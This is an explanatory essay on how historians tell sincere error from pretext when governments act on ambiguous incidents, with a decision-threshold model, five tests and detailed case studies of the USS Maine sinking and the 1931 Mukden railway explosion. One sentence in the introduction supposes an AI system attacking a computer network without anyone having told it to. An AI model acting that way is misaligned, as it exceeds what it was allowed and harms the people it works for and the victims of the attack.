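# Honest misperception and pretext: how governments respond to ambiguous incidents, from the USS Maine to AI

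## Sincere error and pretext: what the terms mean and how to tell them apart

An ambiguous incident is a harmful event whose cause or perpetrator nobody can establish before a government has to decide how to respond. A standard example is the explosion that sank the American battleship USS Maine in Havana harbour in February 1898. Successive inquiries have disagreed about its cause, and the United States was at war with Spain within ten weeks. Governments have gone to war after such events and have also cited them to support arms programmes, sanctions and new laws. Historians usually ask whether the leaders made a sincere mistake about the event or used it as an excuse for something they already wanted. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because investigators may struggle to tell whether an attack on a computer network came from a hostile state, criminals or an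 AI system that nobody had told to attack.

Whether a government misread an incident or used it as a pretext affects more than its leaders' reputations. A government that made a sincere error may stop if the other side offers evidence, an apology or a joint inquiry, but one looking for a reason to act will probably find fault with the evidence or find another reason.

### Terms

Attribution is the finding of who or what caused an incident, together with the confidence attached to it. Governments that act on a wrong or doubtful attribution do so in several different ways:

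- *Honest misperception* is acting on a false belief about an incident that the decision-maker sincerely holds. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they had taken for an attacking fighter.
- *Motivated misperception* is a sincerely held false belief that the decision-maker reached because it suited what he or she already wanted. American officials who wanted Saddam Hussein gone, and so took thin reports of Iraqi weapons in 2002 for proof, would belong here, provided they believed what they said.
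- A *pretext* is an incident that a government gives publicly as the reason for a policy that it wanted on other grounds and that would not depend on the truth about the incident. Austria-Hungary made this use of the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand at Sarajevo in 1914 when it went to war with Serbia.
- A *staged incident* is one that the side using it as a pretext has itself produced. In 1931 Japanese officers blew up a stretch of their own railway near Mukden, in Manchuria, and blamed Chinese soldiers.

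A pretext can be a real event. Archduke Franz Ferdinand was murdered, and his killers had received help in Serbia. The murder was still a pretext, because Vienna's policy did not depend on how far the Serbian government was to blame.

Strategic provocation is similar to staging. Maddox's *How to Start a War* (2015) examines eight cases of it, in which leaders use deception to bring about violence against their own state and then fight in the name of self-defence. The enemy may do the shooting, but the leaders have used deception to bring it about. In 1939 Germany invaded Poland without needing the enemy to shoot. It based the invasion on what the legal scholar Nafziger calls "alleged incidents" along the border, the best known of which SS men had staged at a radio station.

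The terms "sincere error" and "pretext" apply to particular people at particular times rather than to a whole government, because officials in the same government can have different information and motives. A field officer may report an attack in good faith. An intelligence agency that knows what its superiors expect may then leave the doubtful parts out of its summary, and a leader who wants to act may use the summary without asking what is missing. Accounts of the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when American destroyers reported a North Vietnamese attack that never took place, describe some of each. The right term can also change over time. A leader who announces an attack sincerely, learns a week later that it did not happen and keeps citing it has moved from error to pretext.

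### Crises made to justify a war

*Between Peace and War* (1981, revised 2020), by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, gives the best-known account of pretext in the study of international crises. Lebow drew three types of crisis from 27 historical cases. In a brinkmanship crisis, a state challenges an important commitment of another state, expecting the other state to back down. A spinoff crisis grows out of a war, or preparations for a war, with a third party. The type relevant here is "justification of hostility", in which leaders have decided on war before the crisis begins and use the crisis to make the war acceptable at home and abroad.

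In Lebow's account, the initiator exploits a provocation to rouse public opinion, then responds to it with demands that the other side cannot accept. It defends the demands by appealing to principles that most states share, and it denies or plays down its real aims. When the other side refuses, the initiator treats the refusal as grounds for war.

Austria-Hungary's conduct towards Serbia in July 1914, one of Lebow's cases, follows this closely. On 7 July ministers in Vienna, except the Hungarian premier István Tisza, agreed that the demands should be severe enough to make a refusal likely. The note went to Belgrade on 23 July with a 48-hour deadline. Vienna presented it as what any state might ask of a neighbour from which assassins had come, and assured the other powers that it wanted no Serbian territory, although ministers had discussed letting other states take some. Serbia accepted most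 of the points but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in a judicial inquiry in Serbia. Vienna broke off relations the evening it received this reply and declared war three days later.

Corbacho (2005), in *Consecuencias del manejo de crisis internacionales*, argues that in brinkmanship the challenger hopes to win without fighting, so the outcome is not fixed and both sides can try to manage the crisis, but that management is impossible when the initiator is set on conflict and has created the crisis to justify it. The accused state cannot easily tell which kind of crisis it is in, and a concession that would end brinkmanship may only lead to a further demand.

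Lebow's sequence does not cover every pretext. A government that retaliates within hours makes no demands that could be refused. A government that wants a spending programme or a law needs no foreign refusal, only a provocation, an aroused public and a legislature that votes before the facts are known. Where demands do exist, they are still very useful to historians, because drafts and minutes often show whether the people who wrote the demands wanted them accepted.

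### Seeing what one expects and what one needs

Much of the literature on sincere error goes back to Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968). Jervis drew on psychology and history to argue that decision-makers fit new information into the theories and images they already hold, so they tend to perceive what they expect. He added that a theory has more influence when the information is more ambiguous and when the person holds the theory more confidently. An explosion is highly ambiguous evidence when no one knows who caused it, so a government's existing view of its rival will strongly affect whom it blames.

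A minister who has long expected an attack can mistake an accident for one, even if he dreads war. *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), by Jervis, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, separates errors caused by expectations from those caused by wishes and needs. Leaders who feel they must act, perhaps because their position at home is weak, have a motive to see the evidence as convincing and the risks as small.

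How much weight to give to need is less clear. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis doubted that wishful thinking was as common as people supposed, since expectation alone could explain many of the examples. Lebow gives need more weight. His *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) covers all significant uses of force between states since 1945 and finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. He attributes little of it to missing information. He argues that leaders often ignored information they had, that they see what they want to see, and that many of their misjudgments "cannot be considered innocent".

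Lebow's three-quarters figure does not estimate how often governments misread incidents. His definition of miscalculation includes the belief that force will work, or will work easily, as well as mistakes about what an adversary can do or intends. A leader may be right about who sank a ship and still badly wrong about the war that follows. Lebow also leaves out miscalculations that kept the peace, such as when leaders held back because they overrated an opponent. His finding about ignored information does suggest, though, that many cases mix honest and motivated error.

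Expectation and desire are easiest to tell apart when they favor different conclusions. If officials expected to find an accident but wanted to find an attack, their conclusion is evidence of which influenced them more. Usually, though, the same officials have spent years both describing the rival as dangerous and wanting to confront it, so either could have led them to write the same memorandum.

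### A threshold for acting

A small model helps to keep these possibilities apart. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature.

Suppose that a government can act against a rival or do nothing, and count doing nothing as zero. Let *p* be the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival caused the incident. Acting brings a gain *B* if the rival did it and a cost *C* if it did not. The policy also has a value *D* to the government whatever the truth, such as territory, a bigger navy or a law it has failed to pass. The expected value of acting is then

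*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* + *D*,

which is above zero when

*p* > (*C* − *D*) / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold: how probable the rival's guilt must seem before the government acts.

Suppose *B* = 10 and *C* = 30, so that punishing an innocent state is three times as bad as punishing a guilty one is good. With *D* = 0 the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75, so the government acts only if it is fairly sure the rival is guilty. With *D* = 20 the threshold falls to 0.25, and the government may act even when it thinks the rival is probably innocent. At *D* = 30 the threshold is zero, so any suspicion is enough, and above 30 the government acts even when it knows the rival is innocent. *D* can also be negative, if the policy would be a burden in its own right. At *D* = −5 the threshold rises to 0.875, and a government may not respond to an incident that was probably an attack.

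Honest error distorts *p* but leaves the threshold unchanged. A pretext comes from a large *D*, which lowers the threshold. In motivated misperception, a large *D* both lowers the threshold and raises *p*. With *D* = 10, the threshold is 0.5. If a fair reading of the evidence gives *p* = 0.4, the government should hold back. But if its wish to act raises its estimate to 0.6, it goes ahead, and its leaders can truthfully say they thought the rival was guilty.

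On the day of the decision, these governments are hard for outsiders to tell apart. A government with no stake in the policy (*D* = 0) and a belief of 0.8 acts, and so does one with a large stake (*D* = 20) and a belief of 0.3. Their behavior differs only when the evidence improves. If a later inquiry finds little against the rival and the disinterested government's belief also falls to 0.3, that government stops, while the interested one continues.

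The model takes *p* as given, but two perfectly honest governments can arrive at different values from the same report. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, give a way to see why. They separate mistrust, which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from misperception, by which they mean only imperfect observation of its actions. In one of their games a peaceful move looks hostile with probability π, while a hostile move always looks hostile. Let μ be the prior chance that the rival is of the hostile type, and suppose for simplicity that other types never attack. After an alarm, Bayes's rule gives

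*p* = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)π).

With a false-alarm rate π of 0.1, a government that began with μ = 0.1 believes the rival guilty with probability 0.53, while a more suspicious one that began with μ = 0.3 arrives at 0.81. If the threshold for acting is 0.75, only the suspicious government acts, though neither has reasoned badly. If the alarm is less reliable, with π = 0.5, the suspicious government moves only from 0.3 to 0.46. Poor evidence leaves belief close to where it started, so part of what Jervis described is what a careful reasoner would do. People err when they treat a belief that came mostly from their prior as if the incident had confirmed it.

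Acemoglu and Wolitzky's remaining term, misunderstanding, covers uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived. An accused state that knows it did nothing may not realise how guilty it looks, and may not try to clear itself while there is time.

### Five tests

Historians can ask the same questions about the record of each incident, whether it dates from 1898 or 2026, although nobody can measure a dead minister's *p* or *D* directly.

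| Test | Answer that favours sincere error | Answer that favours pretext | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a documented prior policy, meaning a plan or aim on paper before the incident that the incident then served? | None, or one that the deciders had rejected | A plan or draft that the deciders already backed | Planning papers, draft laws, budgets and diaries from before the incident |
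| What did the evidence support at the time? | The belief was reasonable on what was then to hand | Public claims went well beyond it | Raw reports and assessments, with times of receipt |
| How did officials treat doubts? | They passed them up and weighed them | They dropped them, or hid them from those who had to approve the policy | Successive drafts, dissenting notes, message logs |
| Did correction change the policy? | The government paused, reversed or paid compensation | The policy went on under the same reason or a new one | Decisions and speeches from after the correction |
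| Would the policy have followed without the incident? | Probably not | Probably, and soon | Timetables, earlier incidents of the same kind, comparison with other leaders |

In the model, a prior policy suggests a large *D*, and the evidence available at the time shows what *p* should have been. The other questions are about whether *p* made any difference.

Each test can mislead when used alone. Armed forces keep plans for wars that nobody intends to fight, so a plan is weak evidence by itself, and it matters who backed it. Austria-Hungary's chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had repeatedly urged war on Serbia before 1914, and his superiors had turned him down. A historian who found only his memoranda would overstate how settled the policy was before Sarajevo.

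The second test is vulnerable to hindsight, because a report that later proved right looks clearer than it did among a hundred others. It therefore matters a great deal when each report arrived. The record for 1914 is unusually good. On 13 July the Austrian official Friedrich von Wiesner telegraphed from Sarajevo that he had found nothing to show that the Serbian government had directed or prepared the murder, but Austria-Hungary still sent its ultimatum.

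Doubts that disappear from the file may suggest pretext, but hurried staff also drop caveats, and sincere believers find them tiresome. Correction may come too late to be a useful test. Once soldiers have died, a government has new reasons to continue, so keeping a policy after its original justification has failed is weak evidence that the justification was false from the start.

The fifth and last test, whether the policy would have come anyway, is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. Lebow argues that underlying conditions seldom explain a use of force by themselves, and that without a suitable catalyst it may not happen. He counts the Sarajevo murders as a cause of the First World War in their own right. An incident can therefore be a pretext even when the answer to that test is "probably not", since a government can be indifferent to the truth about an incident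 and still need it to stir public anger or win an ally's consent.

Motivated misperception is the hardest kind of error to tell apart from pretext, because in both cases officials already had a policy in mind and often neglected doubts. The difference is whether they privately believed what they claimed. The best evidence of that is whether they said the same thing in diaries and closed meetings as they did in public. Few such records survive, and people who expect historians to read their diaries may write accordingly.

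### Why motives stay in dispute

Scholars were still having such an argument about the 2003 American invasion of Iraq twenty years later. Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) describes the main disagreement as one between "security" and "hegemony". The historian Melvyn Leffler, on the security side, holds that the administration of George W. Bush mainly wanted to protect the country from further attacks after those of 11 September 2001. The political scientist Ahsan Butt, who has read much the same public record, holds that it used the 2001 attacks and the supposed Iraqi weapons as a pretext for a war whose main motive was regional or global dominance.

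Sincere error and pretext are hard to tell apart partly because of the sources. In a review of Leffler's book, Stieb (2023) warned against relying too heavily on top policymakers' memoirs and interviews. Only a few people witnessed the decisions, they have reasons to mislead or rationalise, and for recent events historians lack the archives to check their accounts. The passage of time does not fully solve the problem, since an official who came to believe in the threat because he wanted the war will sincerely remember being afraid.

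Lebow adds, in an article on why states start wars, that Lebow would distinguish initiators driven by need from those with aggressive designs.

 The two can coexist in one cabinet, and a fearful minister and an ambitious one may sign the same order for different reasons.

Other scholars have tried to avoid the problem of private motives by asking what a different leader would have done. The political scientist Frank Harvey used this method on Iraq and concluded that an administration under Al Gore, who lost the 2000 election to Bush, would also have gone to war. Lebow praised the method but allowed that readers might not accept the conclusion. If Harvey is right, the war did not depend on ambitions particular to Bush's circle, and the case for pretext is somewhat weaker. That would still not settle whether Bush believed what he told the public about the weapons.

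## The sinking of the USS Maine, 1898

Historians have long argued about the motives behind the 1898 war between the United States and Spain. President William McKinley, who asked Congress for the power to fight it, kept his thinking private and left the State Department out of many of his decisions. Engineers also still disagreed a hundred years later about why the battleship Maine blew up before the war.

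### From the Cuban revolt to war

Cubans rose against Spanish rule in February 1895. From 1896 the Spanish army forced country people into guarded towns so that they could not supply the rebels, a policy called reconcentration. In his *Message to Congress Requesting a Declaration of War with Spain* of 11 April 1898, McKinley put the number confined at 300,000 or more and wrote that over half had died by March 1897.

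McKinley took office that month, and in the summer he warned Madrid that the war must end. In the autumn a new Spanish government recalled General Valeriano Weyler, who had run the policy, and offered Cuba autonomy under Spanish sovereignty. McKinley gave this time to work, but in December he listed for Congress the measures the United States had not yet tried, including armed intervention. He ruled out forcible annexation, as he reminded Congress the following April.

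On 12 January 1898 a crowd that included Spanish officers rioted in Havana against newspapers that favoured autonomy. McKinley's advisers took the riot as a sign that autonomy was failing, and he sent the Maine to Havana, officially on a friendly visit. The ship arrived on 25 January. At 9.40 p.m. on 15 February an explosion wrecked its front third. The explosion killed 266 of the crew of 354, 252 of them at once and fourteen later from their injuries. Accounts that give 260 deaths omit six men who died in the following months.

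Congress acted before the Navy had finished its inquiry. On 8 and 9 March the two houses unanimously approved $50 million for defence. On 17 March Redfield Proctor, a Republican senator from Vermont who had just visited Cuba, described to the Senate the hunger and disease he had seen in its towns. He left the cause of the sinking to the naval court and said that the loss of the Maine was not the strongest appeal for action. Proctor was known for his moderation, and contemporaries credited his speech with winning over conservatives and businessmen who had been wary of intervention.

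The court signed its findings on 21 March, blaming a mine, and McKinley passed them to Congress a week later. Spain meanwhile made concessions slowly. On 31 March its cabinet offered to leave peacemaking to the new Cuban parliament, which would meet on 4 May, and to accept a truce if the rebels asked for one. By 10 April it had authorised its commander in Cuba to suspend hostilities without waiting for the rebels to ask. That day, in *Mr. Day to Mr. Woodford*, Assistant Secretary of State William Day told the American minister in Madrid that the president would inform Congress of this but declined to make further suggestions to Spain.

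On 11 April McKinley asked Congress for authority to use the army and navy to end the fighting in Cuba. The House voted for force by 311 to 6, the Senate by 42 to 35, and McKinley signed their joint resolution on 20 April. Congress used the resolution to demand that Spain leave Cuba and to disclaim any wish to annex the island. The US Navy began a blockade, Spain declared war on 23 April, and Congress did the same on 25 April, backdating its declaration to 21 April.

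### Doubts before the court sat

On 16 February nobody in Washington had any technical evidence, but many people had already made up their minds about the cause. The Secretary of the Navy, John D. Long, noticed that those who wanted to stay out of Cuba were sure the ship had blown up by accident, while those who wanted to intervene were sure that Spaniards had sunk it. *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed* (Rickover, 1976), an American admiral's re-examination of the case, adds that Long himself leaned towards an accident, as did most of the naval officers whom the *Washington Evening Star* canvassed. The Maine's captain, Charles Sigsbee, cabled on 17 February that it was probably a mine, "perhaps by accident", but that he could only surmise.

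Philip Alger, the Navy's leading ordnance expert, went furthest. In an interview that the *Star* printed on 18 February, he said that mines and torpedoes tore holes in ships but had never been known to explode a magazine, the compartment that holds a ship's ammunition. Fires in coal bunkers were a familiar danger, and one had recently set fire to fittings inside a magazine on the cruiser Cincinnati. George Melville, the Navy's engineer-in-chief, also suspected a magazine explosion. Fisher (2009), in *Destruction of the Maine (1898)*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, notes that an investigative board had warned Long on 27 January that coal could ignite by itself and set off the ammunition next to it.

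Theodore Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, was furious with Alger. He complained to his chief that Alger was taking "the Spanish side", and argued that a mine was certainly possible, "whether probable or not". Roosevelt wanted a bigger fleet, and leading Republicans in Congress were already saying that the disaster proved the country should stop building battleships. He may well have believed that a mine sank the Maine, but he also wanted that to be the answer, and he treated a technical opinion as a matter of loyalty.

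### Mine or coal fire

The main inquiries reached different findings partly because the investigators had such different things to look at.

| Inquiry | What the investigators could examine | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish naval commission, 1898 | Witnesses, the harbour, the sides of the hull | Internal explosion, cause unknown |
| US naval court, 1898 | Survivors, ship's plans, divers' reports from filthy water | Mine towards the bow, which set off the magazines |
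| US Navy board, 1911 | The whole wreck, out of the water | Mine, but some 45 feet further back |
| US Navy engineers, 1976 | Photographs and drawings from 1911 | Internal explosion, probably from a coal fire |
| Computer model, 1998 | Calculations of heat and blast | Either possible, mine somewhat favoured |

The Spanish officers began investigating while the ship was still burning, but their superiors were not neutral. The day after the explosion, the colonial minister cabled Havana to gather every fact that could prove Spain was not to blame. The Spanish Commission reported that witnesses near the ship heard a single explosion and saw no column of water and, afterwards, no dead fish, both of which a mine would normally have produced. Spanish divers found the tears in the ship's sides bent outwards, though mud hid the bottom. Spain asked for a joint examination on 18 February, but Washington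 refused. Without access to the inside of the wreck, the commission called the explosion internal but would not say what had set it off.

Captain William Sampson presided over the American Naval Court of Inquiry, with two other naval officers. Witnesses described two explosions, the first of which had lifted the bow. Divers reported that the keel, the ship's backbone, had bent upwards into an inverted V at frame 18 (frames are a ship's ribs, numbered from the front), about 59 feet from the bow. At that point the keel was about 30 feet above its normal position. The court held that only a mine under the ship could have bent the keel this way, and that the mine had set off the magazines, but it found no evidence of who was responsible. It ruled out a coal bunker fire because an engineer had inspected the coal that day, the alarms worked and the Maine had never had such a fire. Fisher points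 out that the court did not mention the bunker fires on other American ships.

The court did not call Alger or Melville to testify. It asked one technical witness, Commander George Converse, the decisive question of whether an explosion of the magazines alone could have raised the keel as it did. Converse found that difficult to believe, but he was also not sure that a mine could have exploded the magazines. Rickover doubts that a court would have blamed a mine if the same damage had occurred in an American port.

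In 1911 army engineers built a dam of steel cylinders around the wreck and pumped out the water so that a second Navy board could inspect the damage. The board decided that gas from the exploding magazines could account for the inverted V, which had been the first court's main evidence for a mine. It still blamed a mine, because it had found bottom plating bent inwards between frames 28 and 31, under a magazine of 6-inch ammunition, and attributed this to an explosion outside the hull. Rickover speculates that the board's members were unwilling to ask whether there had been a mine at all, thirteen years after a war fought to the cry of "Remember the Maine".

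The Navy sank the hulk in deep water in 1912, so Rickover's two engineers, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, worked from the photographs. Unlike the earlier investigators, they could draw on decades of naval tests and wartime experience of what underwater explosions do to steel hulls. They saw none of the tearing that a mine would leave. They argued that the V formed as the ship sank, when its two halves, joined only by the keel and some plating beside it, rolled and settled in different directions. The blast from the magazine or the inrush of water could have folded the plate inwards. They thought the most likely cause of the explosion was a fire smouldering in coal bunker A-16, next to the 6-inch magazine. Nobody had inspected the bunker for nearly twelve hours before it.

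For the centenary, the National Geographic Society commissioned a computer model from an engineering firm, Advanced Marine Enterprises, with mixed results, according to Fisher's account. The firm calculated that a bunker fire could have heated the nearest powder canister, four inches away behind a steel plate, to more than 645 degrees Fahrenheit within four hours, enough to ignite it. A perfectly placed keg holding 100 pounds of black powder could also have sunk the ship. The firm leaned towards a mine because its engineers thought that a magazine explosion alone would have blown the disputed plate outwards, and because there was a hollow in the harbour bed beneath the ship. The engineers conceded that they had no direct evidence for several of their assumptions, and some of the firm's own analysts rejected the conclusion.

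Much of the dispute therefore concerns one piece of plating. In *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, Fahey (2023), writing as a historian for the US Navy, relays Price's answer to the firm. If a mine had pushed the plate in first, the magazine explosion that followed would have smashed it flat against the outside of the hull. Instead, the plate is folded over and scarred only on its inner face. No one has found any trace of a person who laid a mine, and the authorities in Havana learned that the Maine was coming only the evening before it arrived. Fahey admits that there is no direct proof of the coal fire, but an accident is still much the better explanation.

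### What McKinley asked of Spain

American demands were mostly about Cuba, not the Maine, which suggests that the sinking was not the reason for the war.

On 23 March Stewart Woodford, the American minister in Madrid, met the Spanish ministers for foreign affairs and the colonies. *Mr. Woodford to Mr. Sherman* records that he told them that, "beyond and above the destruction of the Maine", they must agree within a very few days on terms that would bring peace to Cuba, or McKinley would put the whole question to Congress. He talked about deaths on the island, the danger of disease, the lost sugar trade and American investments. He said of the ship only that he expected Spain to deal justly when the time came.

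Washington's terms, set out on 26 March, were that Spain should end reconcentration, feed the people it had displaced and offer the Cubans full self-government. Woodford asked what full self-government meant, and on 28 March Day replied that it meant independence. Rickover thinks that war was almost inevitable from that point. According to Milestone Documents' *William McKinley*, a reference essay on the April message, Spain made minor concessions afterwards but never gave way on independence. The rebels would accept nothing less than independence, so a truce alone would probably have settled little.

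Spain was quite accommodating about the ship itself. *Mr. Woodford to the President* passed on a Spanish memorandum of 26 March proposing that the two governments calmly compare their inquiries and, if they could not reconcile the findings, turn to new investigations and different judges. By 10 April Spain had offered to accept in advance the verdict of impartial experts. McKinley told Congress about this offer the next day and said he had made no reply.

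In his message of 11 April, McKinley asked for authority to use force, as Lyndon Johnson would in 1964 after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Editors have since wrongly called the message a request for a declaration of war. McKinley gave four grounds for intervention: humanity, the protection of Americans in Cuba, the damage to American trade and, "of the utmost importance", the constant menace to peace from a war so close by. He then discussed the Maine in a few short paragraphs, to illustrate the danger. He endorsed the court's finding of a mine and said that responsibility for it "remains to be fixed". He argued that the sinking, "by whatever exterior cause", showed that Spain could not keep a visiting warship safe in its own harbour. This argument does not depend on who laid the mine, but it fails if there was no mine.

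### Why the United States fought

Several historians hold that Congress and an angry public forced a reluctant President McKinley into war, and there is considerable evidence for this view. On 17 February William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* reported that an enemy's "infernal machine" had split the Maine in two. On 30 March, 115 House Republicans, more than half of the party's House members, met to press for action on Cuba, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge feared disaster at the next election if the president did not act. McKinley held Congress off while the naval court of inquiry sat, and he postponed his message from 6 to 11 April to let Americans leave Havana.

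Anger over the ship, however, would have been a reason to demand compensation or the surrender of the culprits, but McKinley demanded independence for Cuba. He may have been following Congress, since many of the Republicans who met on 30 March wanted independence too. In that case he was responding to pressure over Cuba that had been building for three years, and the explosion mainly made that pressure more urgent.

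Other historians think that McKinley already meant to end Spanish rule and that the sinking hastened what he would have done anyway. On this view, his warnings of 1897, his mention of intervention that December and the movement of the fleet towards Cuba in January were all part of one policy. A Naval History and Heritage Command web page calls the sinking a catalyst in this sense. The documents support a slightly weaker claim. McKinley had clearly decided before February that the war in Cuba must stop, but he first formally demanded Cuban independence on 28 March, six weeks after the explosion. Rickover also points out that a government expecting war would hardly have sent a battleship into a harbour with a narrow entrance under Spanish guns.

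In *The War of 1898* and an earlier article on the meaning of the Maine, Louis A. Pérez objects to giving the ship so much attention. He argues that blaming the war on a mysterious explosion makes it look like bad luck and lets people avoid asking what American leaders wanted. In his view, they had long wanted to dominate Cuba. The usual story also leaves out the Cubans, who had been fighting Spain for three years before any American soldier arrived.

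McKinley's message supports Pérez on one important point. He refused to recognise the rebels' republic because American forces would then have to "submit to its direction", and he asked for power to establish a "stable government" on the island. The clause in which Congress disclaimed annexation is the best evidence against Pérez's view. Yet American troops occupied Cuba until 1902, and the United States withdrew them only after Cuba had written an American right of intervention into its constitution. McKinley and his advisers may not have planned this in April 1898, but they made a choice about Cuba when they went to war, and the cause of the Maine explosion does not explain that choice.

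### Sincere belief and a separate policy

The five tests for telling sincere error from pretext give different answers for the American public and for McKinley.

Most people who blamed Spain probably did so sincerely. There were no opinion polls, and the historian Sylvia Hilton finds considerable confusion in accounts of how the press and public opinion affected policy. But according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*, the public at first mostly accepted that the explosion might have been an accident, and the demand for action became overwhelming once the court had blamed a mine. Ordinary readers could not check the divers' work. They had read reports of Spanish cruelty for three years and now had a unanimous finding from senior officers. On that evidence it was reasonable to believe that a mine had sunk the ship, but not that the Spanish government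 had laid it, since the court had not held anyone responsible.

McKinley had better information. On 28 February his consul-general in Havana, Fitzhugh Lee, cabled that he was almost certain that a mine had destroyed the ship and that the Spanish government had no part in it. McKinley's public claims did not go beyond this, and he never accused Madrid of destroying the ship. He therefore does well on the test of what the evidence supported. He already had a policy of ending the war in Cuba, though not necessarily by American force.

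McKinley does worse on the treatment of doubts. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Report of the Naval Court*, he assured members on 28 March that the investigators had neglected "no attainable source of information", although they had not heard the Navy's own leading doubters. Rickover notes that McKinley and Long knew from late February which way the court was leaning and could have insisted on qualified experts. Later studies came too late to affect anything. Spain's offer of an independent inquiry was the one chance to correct the finding before the war, and McKinley let it pass. He would have had strong reasons to accept if he had needed to know who sank the ship.

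Nobody can be sure whether war would have come without the explosion. Rickover thinks a finding of "cause unknown" would have calmed the public and left a slim chance of peace. According to the Milestone Documents essay, a peaceful settlement was implausible by April. A later war, perhaps in the autumn after the rainy season, seems the most likely alternative.

"Pretext" fits McKinley poorly, because he did not give the ship as his main reason. His demand for independence resembles the unacceptable demands in Lebow's account of crises made to justify a war, but there is little sign that his officials hoped Spain would refuse. Woodford certainly did not. In a telegram of 5 April, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he sent home the text of a proposed Spanish truce and wrote that he believed it "means peace". "Pretext" fits some members of Congress better. In the joint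 resolution they described conditions in Cuba as "culminating" in the destruction of a battleship, although no investigator had connected the explosion to those conditions.

In terms of the threshold model, McKinley's estimate of Spain's guilt hardly affected his decision. The public's estimate was high, which brought him votes and volunteers for a policy he supported for other reasons. He did not have to deceive anyone to benefit from this. He told Congress that responsibility for the mine had yet to be determined, but most people who wanted war already blamed Spain.

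## The Mukden railway explosion, 1931

McKinley benefited from a belief about the Maine that he had not created, but in September 1931 officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, created a false belief to suit their aims. They set off a small explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden (now Shenyang), blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region that night. The Japanese cabinet had not ordered the operation, so the plotters had to deceive their own government as well as foreign ones.

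### Japan's position in Manchuria

Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and took over its rights in southern Manchuria, which included a leased territory on the coast, called Kwantung, and the railway running inland from there to Changchun. The South Manchuria Railway Company ran the line and governed a strip of land beside it, including parts of Mukden and Changchun, where Japan controlled the police, taxes and schools. The rest of Manchuria was Chinese. The Kwantung Army, with some 10,000 men, guarded the leased territory and the line.

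The International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE) tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo. According to *Japanese Aggression Against China*, a chapter of its 1948 judgment, the officers had already tried something similar in 1928. A Kwantung Army colonel had the track mined under the warlord Zhang Zuolin's train, killing him, although Japan's prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, was trying to work with Zhang. The plotters then sought an order to muster the whole army, but a staff officer who did not know its purpose blocked it. Tanaka wanted to court-martial those responsible, but the army resisted, and his cabinet fell in July 1929 without having done so.

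Zhang's son and successor, Zhang Xueliang, joined the Chinese Nationalists, who wanted the railway back. In Tokyo, another group of officers planned a riot for March 1931, with 300 practice bombs to alarm the crowd. The army would then declare martial law and install a government willing to take Manchuria, but the war minister stopped the plan.

That summer the army found a grievance in the death of Captain Nakamura Shintaro, whom Chinese soldiers had shot while he was on a military mission, disguised as an agricultural expert. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijuro, was close to settling the case by negotiation. On the afternoon of 18 September the Chinese chief of staff in Mukden told the Japanese consul-general, Hayashi, that the officer responsible was under arrest and would face a court-martial at once.

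### The explosion and the attack

The main planners in Manchuria were two Kwantung Army staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishiro and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji. Itagaki had told a friend in May 1930 that diplomacy could not solve the disputes with China and that Japan should drive out Zhang Xueliang and set up a new state. Ishiwara expected Japan to fight a great war with the United States one day and wanted Manchuria's resources for it.

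The plotters kept the secret badly. A company commander at Fushun, a nearby coal town, told local officials that something might happen in Mukden on 18 September and that he would need a night train. Hayashi reported this to Shidehara, who complained to the war minister, Minami Jiro. Minami sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to stop the plot, but Tatekawa supported it, and an ally in Tokyo warned the plotters by telegram that he was coming. On the 18th they took him to an inn in Mukden. He mentioned to Itagaki that their superiors were worried about the conduct of young officers, and Itagaki offered to discuss it the next day. Tatekawa later told a friend that he had listened to the firing in the company of geisha and then slept soundly.

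The explosion came at about ten that night, beside the barracks of a Chinese brigade just north of the city. The Japanese army said that a Lieutenant Kawamoto was on patrol with six men when he heard it, found a piece of rail missing and came under fire from the fields. Minutes later the southbound train ran over the gap and reached Mukden on time. A larger charge would have looked more like a Chinese attack, but would also have delayed the army's own troop trains.

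At 11.30 p.m. Japanese troops attacked the barracks with artillery and machine guns while the lights were still on. Zhang had ordered his men not to resist, and most of them fled. The Japanese said they had buried 320 Chinese soldiers, and they lost two men themselves. Another regiment attacked the walled city, where only the police fought back and about 75 of them died. By 7.30 a.m. the Japanese held the arsenal and the airfield. They had used heavy guns that they had secretly installed in Mukden eight days earlier.

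General Honjo Shigeru, the Kwantung Army's commander, learned of the fighting at about 11 p.m. from a news agency. His staff urged him to commit all his forces, and he agreed. Japanese troops went into action almost simultaneously along some 400 miles of railway. The supposed reason was that someone had shot at seven Japanese soldiers. The army took Tsitsihar in the north in November and Harbin in February 1932. In March, Japanese officers set up a state called Manchukuo under Puyi, the last emperor of China.

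### Deceiving Tokyo

The plotters treated Japan's own diplomats as obstacles. Morishima, a member of Hayashi's staff, went to the army's office in Mukden that night and argued for negotiation. Itagaki asked whether the consulate meant to interfere with military command, and Major Hanaya drew his sword. Hayashi telephoned Itagaki several times to say that China would not resist, but Itagaki answered that the prestige of the state and the army was at stake.

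When the cabinet met in Tokyo at ten the next morning, Minami reported that Chinese troops had fired first and called the response "an act of righteous self-defense". He had strong reason to doubt this, because he had sent Tatekawa to stop a plot set for the night of the explosion. The ministers resolved to keep the affair from spreading. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro recalled that almost every day after that, Minami showed him a line on a map that the army would not cross, and the army crossed it.

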